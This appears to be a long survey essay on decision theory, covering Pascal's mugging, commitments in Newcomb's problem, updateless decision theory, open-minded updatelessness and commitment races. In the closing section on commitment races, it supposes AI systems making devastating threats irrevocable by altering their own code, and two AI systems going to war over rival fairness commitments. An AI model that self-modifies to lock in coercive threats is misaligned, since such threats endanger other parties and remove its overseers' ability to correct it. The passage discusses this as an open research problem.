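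### Is refusing the best plan?

Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximise expected utility, and urges him to plan for the next encounter. Pascal agrees and resolves to bind himself to whichever plan looks best today.

Pascal does not know what tomorrow's mugger will look like, so he considers every possible appearance. For each one, let p be the probability he now assigns to the mugger being honest, given that appearance. When they meet, Pascal will update to p, and the mugger will promise u days, with u large enough that p × u exceeds 1. Accepting will then have a higher expected value than refusing, and Pascal can see this today. Because this holds for every appearance, his best plan is to accept every offer.

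By Pascal's values, paying is therefore the better choice both when he plans ahead and when the mugger arrives. Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's strategy, but in Russell's first version of the story, the same muggers come with the same offers whatever Pascal plans. An agent with Pascal's values has no reason to adopt a policy of refusing unless muggers respond to that policy or the agent expects to misjudge their offers.

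### Do payers attract muggers?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that taking such threats seriously lets anyone "yank my chain" by naming big enough numbers, and that matters will get much worse "once word gets around". Rupert (2018), in *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*, similarly argues that an agent regularly persuaded by such arguments is open to exploitation by others, even if exploitation is unlikely in the case at hand. Rupert suggests that an agent that notices this weakness should think for longer before it acts, which is more cautious than always refusing.

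If muggers avoid people who never pay, refusing has an effect in advance that it lacks on the spot, like one-boxing. A simple model, which none of these writers uses, shows how much this effect can achieve. Suppose that a payer can expect 10⁻²⁰ genuine offers in a lifetime, that each is worth $10³⁰ to them, and that each payment costs $5. The genuine offers are worth 10⁻²⁰ × $10³⁰ = $10 billion on average. If a reputation for paying attracts F false muggers, refusing is the better policy only if

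F × $5 > $10 billion,

or F > 2 billion, about a quarter of the world's population.

The threshold is the same for a payer who runs out of money. If the genuine offer is equally likely to come at any point in the queue, each $5 payment has an expected return of $10 billion ÷ F, so it is worth making until F passes 2 billion. If muggers promise ten times as much without becoming less credible, the threshold rises to 20 billion, which is more than the world's population. Arnauld's warning doesn't persuade Pascal for the same reason. He expects a surplus from every mugging, so he is delighted to hear about the gang.

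If a reputation for paying did attract enough muggers, the best policy would conflict with the best choice once a mugger arrives. Suppose the reputation attracts 3 billion false muggers, ten approach even a known refuser, and genuine offers come equally often to both. A payer spends $15 billion to gain an expected $10 billion, so refusing is better by $5 billion. But when a mugger approaches the refuser, the chance that the offer is genuine is about 10⁻²⁰ ÷ 10 = 10⁻²¹, so paying just this once has an expected gain of about $1 billion if nobody finds out. The offer is more credible because the refuser's reputation has kept most of the frauds away. A CDT agent would pay in secret, while an agent that sticks to its policy would refuse.

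The argument that payers attract muggers gives real people a good reason to refuse, because ordinary fraudsters can credibly promise only small prizes. It does not justify refusing every offer when the promised reward has no limit.

### When the mugger makes a threat

If the mugger offers a huge prize, only people who pay have a chance of getting it, and a policy of refusing saves only small payments. If the mugger makes a threat, however, a policy of paying can itself increase the chance of the catastrophe. Suppose some beings really can carry out Yudkowsky's threat but make it only to people they expect to pay. People who pay then receive genuine threats as well as false ones, and a being that has taken the money might kill its victims anyway.

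A second simple model compares the two policies. Let a be the probability that the being correctly forecasts how its target will respond, H the harm it threatens, and c the probability that it causes the harm even after payment. It always causes the harm if the target refuses. Refusers receive a threat only when the being makes a mistake, so refusing is the better policy if

(1 − a) × H < a × (c × H + $5).

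The probability that such a being exists would multiply both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out. If H is enormous, the $5 is negligible and H cancels out too, leaving 1 − a < a × c. With a being that forecasts at 99.9% accuracy, refusing is better if payment fails to prevent the harm more than about once in a thousand times. Threatening more people does not change this condition, whereas promising a larger prize always makes an offer more tempting.

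This advantage depends on payers being in danger too. If payment always prevents the harm, c is zero, and the condition is the same as for ordinary blackmail. With H at $10³⁰, refusing would then be better only if the being made fewer than about five mistakes in 10³⁰ forecasts. The policy also doesn't protect against a being that threatens everyone, whether or not it expects them to pay.

Once a threat has arrived, its target can no longer prevent it by having a policy of refusing. As in blackmail, paying now looks better, because it reduces the expected harm from H to c × H for only $5. Commitment therefore gives a much stronger reason for adopting a policy of refusing threats than for one of refusing offers, but it does not make the policy easier to defend after a threat has arrived.

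### Planning for one's own mistakes

Pascal might also want to bind himself because he does not trust his own judgement. In Russell's dialogue, Arnauld points out that a small error, such as confusing 10⁻¹⁶ with 10⁻¹⁹, can make a bad deal seem good.

They start with a simple case. Half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is

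½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough days to make the offer seem worth 1.5 times the wallet.

| Pascal's estimate on the spot | Happy days promised | Value of the offer on the spot | Value judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who strike him as relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. He finds this bizarre, but a surprisingly low estimate of a mugger's honesty is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger has raised the promised reward to offset the low estimate.

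If the mugger seems relatively honest, the best plan is now to refuse, even though the calculation on the spot favours paying. The conflict disappears if Pascal remembers in the alley that his guesses about people are worthless and keeps his estimate at 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld replies that a more realistic Pascal can judge people a little, so he should revise his estimate somewhat, but he may revise it by the wrong amount.

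There is also a reason to expect overestimates. Suppose someone is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, their estimates average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Russell's characters conclude that people should plan to scale down some estimates of very small probabilities, but scale up those that are surprisingly low.

This protects Pascal only from muggers who promise too little. In the simple case, an offer that seems worth 100 happy days when his probability estimate is 10⁻¹⁶ is really worth about 50, and he should still plan to accept it. Larger errors call for a larger correction, but the correction is always finite, so a big enough promise can outweigh it.

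### The price of refusing

The remaining answers change the calculation itself, so that an agent can refuse without a prior commitment, but each has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2021) prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends risking great gains at terrible odds for an enormous prize. A timid theory permits giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

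Kosonen retells the example of a dying person with one year to live. The devil offers ten years instead, with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person has given up a certain year for a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. To avoid this, they must either refuse a trade that seems clearly good or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

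Accepting recklessness doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry out its plans either. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ happy days if this takes n tosses. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is infinite. Suppose an agent with Pascal's values holds a ticket for a slightly better game that pays 2ⁿ + 1 days. Whatever it wins will be finite, so once it knows the result, it will pay $100 to exchange its winnings for a new ticket to the ordinary game. It foresees this and prefers the better game, so it pays $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, even though it could have kept its original ticket for nothing. Kosonen, who takes the case from Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, concludes that agents who would pay the mugger are dynamically inconsistent too.

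### Bounded utility

One way to resist the mugger is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent that values no outcome at more than 20 billion units. If a mugger asks for 20 units, the agent refuses unless it thinks the chance of repayment is above one in a billion, however much the mugger promises.

The limit on utility is the same before and after the mugger arrives, so the agent still prefers to refuse, as planned, and needs no resolve to do so. If the mugger supplies striking evidence and the probability rises above one in a billion, the agent may pay, and it could have planned in advance to do so. But the limit must be low enough to justify refusing. If Pascal's limit were above 10¹⁶ happy days, a large enough promise would still persuade him at his original odds.

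Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require bounded utilities. But bounded utilities cause problems near the limit. Branwen imagines an immortal agent that reaches its maximum utility after a million years and then has no reason to do anything, even eat. Kosonen compares two coin tosses. The first brings many happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. The second brings far more happy lives on heads but two headaches on tails. If the value of the lives in the first toss is already close to the limit, the extra lives in the second can count for less than the extra headache.

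Branwen considers these consequences unacceptable. They are more troubling for someone deciding for humanity than for someone deciding about their own life, because it is at least plausible that extra days eventually matter less to the person who lives them.

### Probabilities that shrink with the promise

Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives a good answer. He thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but much less chance of 20,000. He becomes vulnerable to the mugger only when he assigns a single probability to *any* promise the mugger might make. The philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this step, arguing that the probability should fall faster than the value of the promise rises.

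Branwen argues that no minimum probability could apply to every possible promise, because infinitely many such probabilities would add up to infinity. But an infinite sum is a problem only if the outcomes exclude one another. The probability that the mugger would keep a promise *if* he made it could be the same for every promise without contradiction. Pascal therefore needs a substantive reason to doubt larger promises more.

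The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to doubt threats against many people. In a world with N people, they cannot all control one another's fate, so the probability that a given person controls everyone else's should fall in proportion to N. Kosonen points out that this does not help much against an offer to extend only Pascal's own life, since it is less surprising for someone to have great control over their own future.

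If the probability falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, the mugger can raise the expected reward by promising more. If it falls faster, Branwen points out, an agent might accept 2,000 deals at one cent each but refuse a single $20 deal with the same total reward. Branwen therefore favours a probability that falls in exact proportion to the reward's growth, so that the expected reward never exceeds a fixed amount.

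An agent with such probabilities can plan to refuse and will still want to refuse when it hears the figure. But it is hard to choose them in advance for everything a mugger might say. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, have Pascal propose that the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss is

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Every promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger next introduces his boss and tells Pascal she guarantees that if he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The 2ˣ colleagues cancel this factor, so each possible promise adds up to a millionth of a day to the total, which has no limit. The total remains unlimited even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story sounds crazy.

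Pascal could put 2ˣ into the denominator of the formula for his prior, and he would then be safe until the mugger made an offer that the new formula didn't handle. But he admits that he would make the change only to keep his wallet. If he has to revise his prior after every offer, he never had a policy that covered those offers in advance.

Another difficulty is that striking evidence can lead an agent to pay a mugger who it is still almost certain is lying. Suppose that an agent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ ÷ N to a threat against N people. Paying then saves 10⁻¹⁶ lives on average, however large N is, so the agent refuses. Now the mugger makes the stars flash on and off in sequence, which is 10¹⁵ times as likely if his story is true as if it is false. Paying now saves about 0.1 lives on average, which is well worth $5, so the agent pays. But if N is 10³⁰, the agent still gives the story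 a probability of only about 10⁻³¹.

Branwen finds that Hanson's rule produces the same excessive doubt about ordinary matters. Preventing global warming might affect hundreds of billions or trillions of future people, so the rule would assign a prior probability near zero to the claim that anyone alive today can do anything about it.

### Many muggers

An old reply to Pascal's wager is that there may be many gods, and that one of them might reward only people who don't believe. Hiller and Hasan apply the same idea to the mugger. In their dialogue, a stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal declines the offer, and that one of the mugger's companions then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he declined. This is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The two possibilities cancel out, and Pascal is left with a choice between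 keeping and losing his wallet.

On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal by mentioning a remote reward for paying but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. Pascal can refuse without ignoring small probabilities in general. He still counts the slight harm his car does to the climate, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. He also moves away from a mugger who might knock him out. The chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but moving away makes each of those blows less likely.

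Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply. All infinite rewards can seem equal, so it is easy to say that the rewards of different gods cancel out, but finite rewards have to cancel exactly. Suppose the chance of the reward is 10⁻¹⁶ if Pascal pays, and smaller by one part in a trillion if he refuses. If the promised reward is 10³⁰ happy days, that difference of 10⁻²⁸ is worth 100 happy days.

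Whether the policy survives the mugger's arrival therefore depends on what the mugger's words are evidence for. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks the threat deserves some weight because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replies that someone who opens with an outrageous lie for profit is not a typical speaker. Hiller and Hasan argue that the request is evidence against the mugger's powers, since a being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to need money. If one in a million such beings would ask for it, compared with one in a hundred frauds, the request lowers the odds of real powers relative to fraud by a factor of 10,000.

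This is a good reason to think a mugger's bare word does not favour paying. It does not show that all the remote possibilities balance exactly, and Hiller and Hasan claim only that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. If he had such a reason, they say, perhaps he should take the offer. An agent that accepts their reply can therefore plan to refuse and still endorse that plan while the mugger only talks. Striking evidence would break the symmetry, and it would not have to be very strong, since a slight imbalance is sufficient if the reward is large enough.

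### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest answer is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century for the St. Petersburg game. Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Condorcet set it at one in 144,768. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶, far below both thresholds, so he would ignore the offer both before and after the mugger arrives.

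A crude version of the rule is easy to exploit. Branwen imagines a friend who treats any probability of one in 20 or less as zero. Someone offers to roll a twenty-sided die, pay the friend a penny on 1 to 19, and take an astronomical sum from the friend on 20. The friend considers only the pennies, plays repeatedly, and is soon ruined.

Kosonen shows that more careful versions also make an agent's later choices conflict with its earlier plans. Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold and otherwise values money in proportion to its amount. It has a ticket with a 0.015% chance of winning $1 million. If the ticket wins, a dealer will offer to exchange the million for a 50% chance of $10 million, and the agent will accept. Before the draw, the expected exchange turns the ticket into a 0.0075% chance of $10 million, which is below the threshold and therefore worth nothing to the agent. Without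 the exchange, the ticket is worth $150, so the agent will pay, say, $100 to rule the exchange out, although it could avoid it for free by declining the dealer's offer.

A resolute agent can avoid the loss by planning to decline and then declining. Kosonen accepts that this is tolerable here, but describes a second case in which resoluteness leads to disaster. In a version with numbers that fit Buffon's threshold, the agent has a 99.98% chance of simply receiving a penny. Otherwise, it must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 49% chance of terrible suffering and a 51% chance of a penny.

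| | Chance of suffering if it plans to gamble | Extra chance of a penny if it plans to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.0098% (ignored) | 0.0102% (counted) |
| When it has to choose | 49% (counted) | 51% (counted) |

In advance, the agent ignores the suffering and plans to gamble for the penny. When the choice arrives, it wants to refuse, but a resolute agent gambles anyway. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice". An agent that rejects resolute choice still faces part of the problem, because it would bind itself to the gamble in advance if it could. Kosonen considers several other rules for avoiding such losses and finds that each fails in some version of the case or is hard to justify.

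Resolute choice is therefore a poor way to fix this answer to the mugger. The agent's original plan looked good only because it ignored a risk that later became too large to ignore, so following through on the plan preserves that mistake.

Evidence can have an equally abrupt effect in the mugging case. If the mugger's tricks raise the probability that he is honest from just below one in 10,000 to just above it, the value of a promised 10¹⁸ happy days jumps from zero to about 10¹⁴, so a mugger who can get his victim past that threshold can ask for almost anything.

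Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that applying the rule only to suspicious cases such as the mugger's fails too, because any procedure for separating the problematic small probabilities from the harmless ones either is as fanatical as ordinary expected utility theory or produces cyclic preferences.

### Muggings without a mugger

Hiller and Hasan's mugger eventually tells the reader that he might secretly be the next person they speak to, so they should hand that person their wallet just in case. Nobody has made an offer or would learn that the reader refuses such offers, so the argument about attracting muggers does not apply. The many-muggers reply still applies, because the reader seems just as likely to receive the bliss by carrying on as usual.

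A mugger who appeals to research is harder to dismiss. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes one who cites studies of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) instead of claiming magical powers. If the evidence shows that one act makes a catastrophe slightly less likely than another does, the possibilities on each side no longer cancel out. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the risks Balfour discusses are symmetrical, but they accept that their reply works only for those risks.

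Russell's Arnauld describes a similar choice with no mugger in it. Future donors could either buy nets that reliably protect children from fevers or fund a speculative project with a tiny chance of helping far more people. A policy of refusing to pay strangers wouldn't help them choose, but a policy of correcting for their own overestimates would. That policy works better for them than for Pascal, because nobody sets the size of the prize after hearing their corrected probability.

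## Which new facts justify dropping a commitment?

An agent that has committed to leaving the $1,000 may later learn something that makes it want to take the money. If it sees that the large box is full, keeping the commitment will cost it $1,000. But it expected this when it committed, and it accepted the cost because agents who do so usually find $1 million. If it instead learns that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box, then it was wrong to think that its commitment made the million more likely.

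Seeing the million does not change the figures that favoured the commitment in advance, which were $990,010 against $11,000 with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If a coin toss decides the contents, the figures are:

- taking one box if the large one is full: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500
- always taking both boxes: ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000

The commitment was therefore a mistake by the same standard that made it attractive, so an agent can drop it and still aim to follow the best strategy. A careful agent would have committed from the start to leaving the $1,000 unless the predictor turned out to be a fraud.

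### How sure must the agent be?

Evidence of fraud is rarely conclusive. Suppose the agent has heard a rumour, let g be the probability that the predictor is a fraud given that rumour, and assume that a genuine predictor would take the rumour into account. Being disposed to leave the $1,000 gains $979,010 on average with a genuine predictor and loses $500 with a fraud, so it is the better disposition if

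(1 − g) × $979,010 > g × $500,

or g < 0.9995. An agent that is 99% sure it faces a fraud should still want this disposition, which gains it about $9,300 on average.

The agent also has a motive to believe the rumour, because believing it would justify taking another $1,000. If the agent would convince itself that the rumour is true one time in ten when the predictor is genuine, and the predictor foresees which times, the agent loses about $98,000 on average.

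The same event can be both an expected loss and evidence of a mistake. In the version where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best strategy includes leaving the $1,000 even when the box is empty. If the agent gave fraud a 1% chance beforehand, finding the box empty raises that to about 34%. But a predictor with a 34% chance of being a fraud is still right about 83% of the time on average. The agent would therefore adopt the same strategy for another game with it, so the empty box alone does not show that the strategy was a mistake.

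### Reconsidering and revising

Most philosophical work on reconsidering plans is about temptation. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines resolutions as intentions that people form partly to defeat contrary desires they expect to have, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. Persisting can also be unreasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would merely be stubborn to carry on.

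Holton adds that people do not show weakness of will when they revise a resolution because they have become convinced it rested on a false premise, even if their new belief is unreasonable. The exception is a belief that is a rationalisation produced by the desires they had resolved to resist. An agent that drops its commitment after discovering a fraud is therefore not weak-willed, but one that talks itself into suspecting fraud because it wants the $1,000 is.

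Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A resolution gives a person a reason not to reopen the question when a desire they expected prompts them to. Once they have reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many. Holton intends this distinction to answer Bratman's objection that people cannot create a reason for an act just by intending it. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

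According to Holton, two reasonable rules conflict in Kavka's toxin puzzle. One rule favors reconsidering the intention to drink the toxin, because the money has arrived and the intention has served its purpose. The other favors not reconsidering, because the wish to avoid the illness is the very desire the resolution was supposed to overcome. Holton thinks anyone who does reconsider should decide not to drink. An agent that sees the million in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, since the million is already there but the agent expected to want the extra $1,000.

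Nobody can escape this conflict by deciding not to reconsider, because making that decision already involves reconsidering. Holton thinks people have to leave the question closed out of habit. If a god gave the necessities of life only to people who intended to endure pointless suffering later, parents would be right to raise their children never to reopen such resolutions. Such a habit could benefit an agent that often meets predictors, but it is hard to justify for one that will meet a predictor only once.

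In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) asks whether people who had committed themselves to one-boxing would be irrational not to reconsider when the time came, but does not answer the question. The same lecture notes describe a captain whose instruments detect an attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain expects further attacks, so plans to fire missiles across the whole arc instead of working out the attacker's exact position. If the captain reconsidered later, he or she would find the exact position and fire only one missile. The original plan is still rational because it uses extra missiles to save time. The example shows that a plan can be worth following even if its maker would revise it on reflection. But it gives little support to one-boxing, since an agent looking at two open boxes needs no time to work out that both together hold $1,000 more than one.

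Ginet, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's 2009 book of the same name, proposes a way to tell ordinary resolutions from the resolution to drink the toxin. People who resolve to resist a temptation expect that any later change of mind would be a mistake, so they can reasonably hope not to reconsider, whereas people who resolve to drink the toxin expect that their later change of mind would be correct. By this test, an agent should not hope to avoid reconsidering its commitment to take one box when it sees the million, because it will then correctly judge that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

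### Testing the rules

These rules, together with those of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman, give the following verdicts on an agent that planned to leave the $1,000 and had not considered the possibility of fraud:

| Rule | It sees the full box | It learns that the predictor is a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan unless something has happened that it did not allow for (McClennen) | Keep | Drop |
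| Keep it if carrying it out leaves the agent better off than never having had it (Gauthier) | Keep | Drop |
| Keep it if the agent would not regret this afterwards (Bratman) | Drop | Drop |
| Do not reconsider because of a desire the agent had resolved to resist (Holton) | Keep | Drop |
| Reconsider once the plan has served or lost its purpose (Holton) | Drop | Drop |
| Keep it if a change of mind would be an error (Ginet) | Drop | Drop |

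Under all the rules, the agent should drop the commitment if the predictor turns out to be a fraud. The rules give different answers when the agent learns that the box is full. That is the familiar dispute about whether an agent should take a loss it accepted in advance.

Some philosophers doubt that a resolution could hold even if it should. On Holton's later view, a resolution pairs an intention to act with an intention not to reconsider. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that whatever makes another episode of a television series tempting also makes it tempting to reconsider the resolution to stop watching. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which people can have because they care about following through on their plans. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that temptation can overcome this desire too, and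 that perfect adherence to resolutions is obsessive. A runner who never departs from a training plan is likely to get injured or burn out. Liberman's proposal would not help an agent that wants only money, since such an agent has no separate desire to follow through.

Andreou points out that people can act against their preferences out of habit or by following a plan without deliberating. An agent could therefore leave the $1,000 without reconsidering, but this does not show that doing so is rational. Andreou also suggests that a good way of deliberating will not conflict with the best act if both are judged by the same standard, either as wholes or moment by moment. In Newcomb's problem, judging as wholes favours one-boxing if the whole includes the forecast, while judging moment by moment favours two-boxing, so an agent still has to choose between the standards.

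### Whose prior, and from when?

To call a commitment a mistake, an agent needs to know which commitment would have been right. For updateless theories, this depends on the prior. Meacham considers three interpretations of the initial probabilities in cohesive decision theory, on which an agent follows the strategy that looked best at the start:

- **The agent's own first credences**, meaning its earliest degrees of belief. Meacham finds this choice arbitrary, since it is unclear why the first credences should matter more than, say, the last.
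- **The credences the agent should have if it had no evidence at all.** Meacham finds these more attractive. Objective Bayesians think they are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ from one agent to another.
- **The initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.** The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb suggested this option, which makes the theory resemble ideal observer theories in ethics.

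The choice can reverse the theory's advice. Imagine a counterfactual mugging that depends on an old fact instead of a coin toss. A perfect predictor asks for $100 because a certain volcano did not erupt in 1203. If it had erupted, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 otherwise. Two agents have both looked up the answer and know that there was no eruption. Before they had any evidence, one gave an eruption a probability of 50% and the other 0.5%. By these priors, a strategy of paying is worth:

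- with a prior of 50%: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- with a prior of 0.5%: 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

Under an updateless theory, the first agent should pay and the second should refuse, although they now agree about every relevant fact. Paying is the better strategy if the prior probability of an eruption is above about 0.0099, and only the first agent's prior was that high. This difference in priors continues to matter however much evidence they share. Under CDT or EDT, it would no longer matter, because both agents would refuse.

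One agent could even have both priors, if its initial credence in an eruption was 0.5% but should have been 50% without evidence. It would then refuse to pay on Meacham's first interpretation and pay on his second. Appealing to an ideal subject could settle the matter only if there is a fact about which credences that subject would start with, and subjective Bayesians may deny this. Using the agent's latest credences as the prior would avoid the problem, but paying would then be worth −$100, the same as when the agent decides on the spot, and the theory would no longer be updateless.

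Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how long a prior can influence an agent's choices. An agent pays $100 in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, and a week later the predictor returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives each result a probability of one half, so the agent should pay again. After a year of weekly requests, it has lost $5,200. If the predictor would have paid $10,000 every week had the agent won the toss, the arrangement had an expected value of 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 before the toss, so a supporter can say the agent accepted the risk of this loss. This defence works for a coin the agent knows to be fair, but it is much weaker for the volcano. There, an agent whose 50% was a bad guess would also pay every week, whatever it learned about the volcano.

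An agent's prior can also include beings that affect its choices in worlds where they don't exist. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes lizards that reward only agents who reject counterfactual muggings in all other worlds. If the prior gives the lizards enough weight, an updateless agent should refuse to pay the predictor even after learning that its own world has no lizards.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

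An agent can also lack a prior for something because it has never thought of it. Cohesive decision theory assumes a strategy that covers every decision problem the agent might face, but real agents cannot list them all. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond when it becomes aware of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, though the plan may not cover the new situation. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset if it had known of the possibility, then follows whichever strategy still available to it is best under that prior.

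They illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice gets −10 for a crash, −1 for swerving while her opponent dares, and 0 for daring while her opponent swerves. Her opponent moves first and perfectly predicts what she will do. Alice plans to dare whatever happens, because an opponent who predicts this does best by swerving. Then the opponent dares, and Alice considers for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and dare no matter what.

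| Alice's response to a daring opponent | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 50% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is the prior probability that Alice's opponent is crazy, daring is worth −10 × p on average, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice would dare regardless of p.

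An open-minded Alice changes her plan only if she should have chosen a different one at the outset. She still does not update on what she sees. If she would dare, a normal opponent would have foreseen it and swerved, so an opponent who hasn't swerved must be crazy, and daring now means a certain crash. If her revised prior that the opponent is crazy is 5%, she dares anyway. For the same reason, an agent that had never thought of fraudulent predictors could revise its plan after discovering one, but not merely because it saw a full box, which it had already considered.

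The proposal depends on how agents should set their revised priors, which Macé and colleagues leave open. If Alice divides her belief equally between the two types, p is 50% and she swerves. A popular alternative, reverse Bayesianism, requires only that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If she had thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after she learns that hail is possible. This requirement does not determine the probability of hail, so Alice cannot use it to work out whether p is above 1/10. Some philosophers reject even this requirement, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

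The original idea also allowed agents to revise their priors after reflecting on how to set them. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The limit on such changes matters because without it, an agent could conclude on reflection that it should have started with its present beliefs, and so abandon any commitment as soon as keeping it became disadvantageous.

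Open-mindedness also lets others manipulate the agent. If a normal opponent foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy opponents, it can make her think of them by daring. She then gets −1, when she could have had 0 by always daring. Macé and colleagues consider a rule that lets an agent revise its plan only if nobody could exploit the revision. Under this rule, at p = 50%, Alice would dare and accept an average payoff of −5 to avoid losing 1 to a manipulative opponent. They prefer to allow exploitable revisions, which seems right at these stakes.

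### Committing before others do

Alice could avoid the manipulation by making her plan irrevocable before she thinks further, but her opponent has the same incentive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are both "bullies", who threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards", who give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done. The outcome depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on which commits first by the clock.

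Suppose Alice will have to swerve if she waits, which is worth −1 to her. Let k be the probability that the other driver has already irrevocably committed to daring without knowing what Alice will do. If an uncommitted driver always swerves, committing to dare is worth −10 × k to Alice, so she should commit if k is below 1/10. But if both drivers think k is low and commit, they crash and each gets −10.

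Even agents that try to be fair can end up this way. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems go to war when they meet because each has committed to punishing anyone who bullies it, but they define a fair bargain differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

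Suppose Ann and Bob must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of their maximum, so Ann gets $66.67 and Bob $33.33. If Ann has committed to the second solution and Bob to the first, their demands add up to $116.67 and neither gets anything. Both would have done better under either solution.

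Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make bad commitments, because each gains by committing early, when it knows less, although they would all benefit from learning more first. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but this offers limited reassurance about AI systems, which might make such threats irrevocable by altering their own code. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it can be premature in the same way. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

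*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might prevent disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly, as Ann's and Bob's do by $16.67.

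Open-minded agents could abandon a commitment that turned out to rest on ignorance, but this makes their commitments less effective as threats. Macé and colleagues note that an agent might choose to become closed-minded if others can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so respond to it more favourably. The race to commit therefore gives agents a reason to give up the ability to correct their mistakes. Newcomb's predictor does not pressure an agent to rule out exceptions in this way, because it is not trying to extract a concession. In a negotiation, the other side may reveal a new possibility because it wants the agent to drop its commitment.
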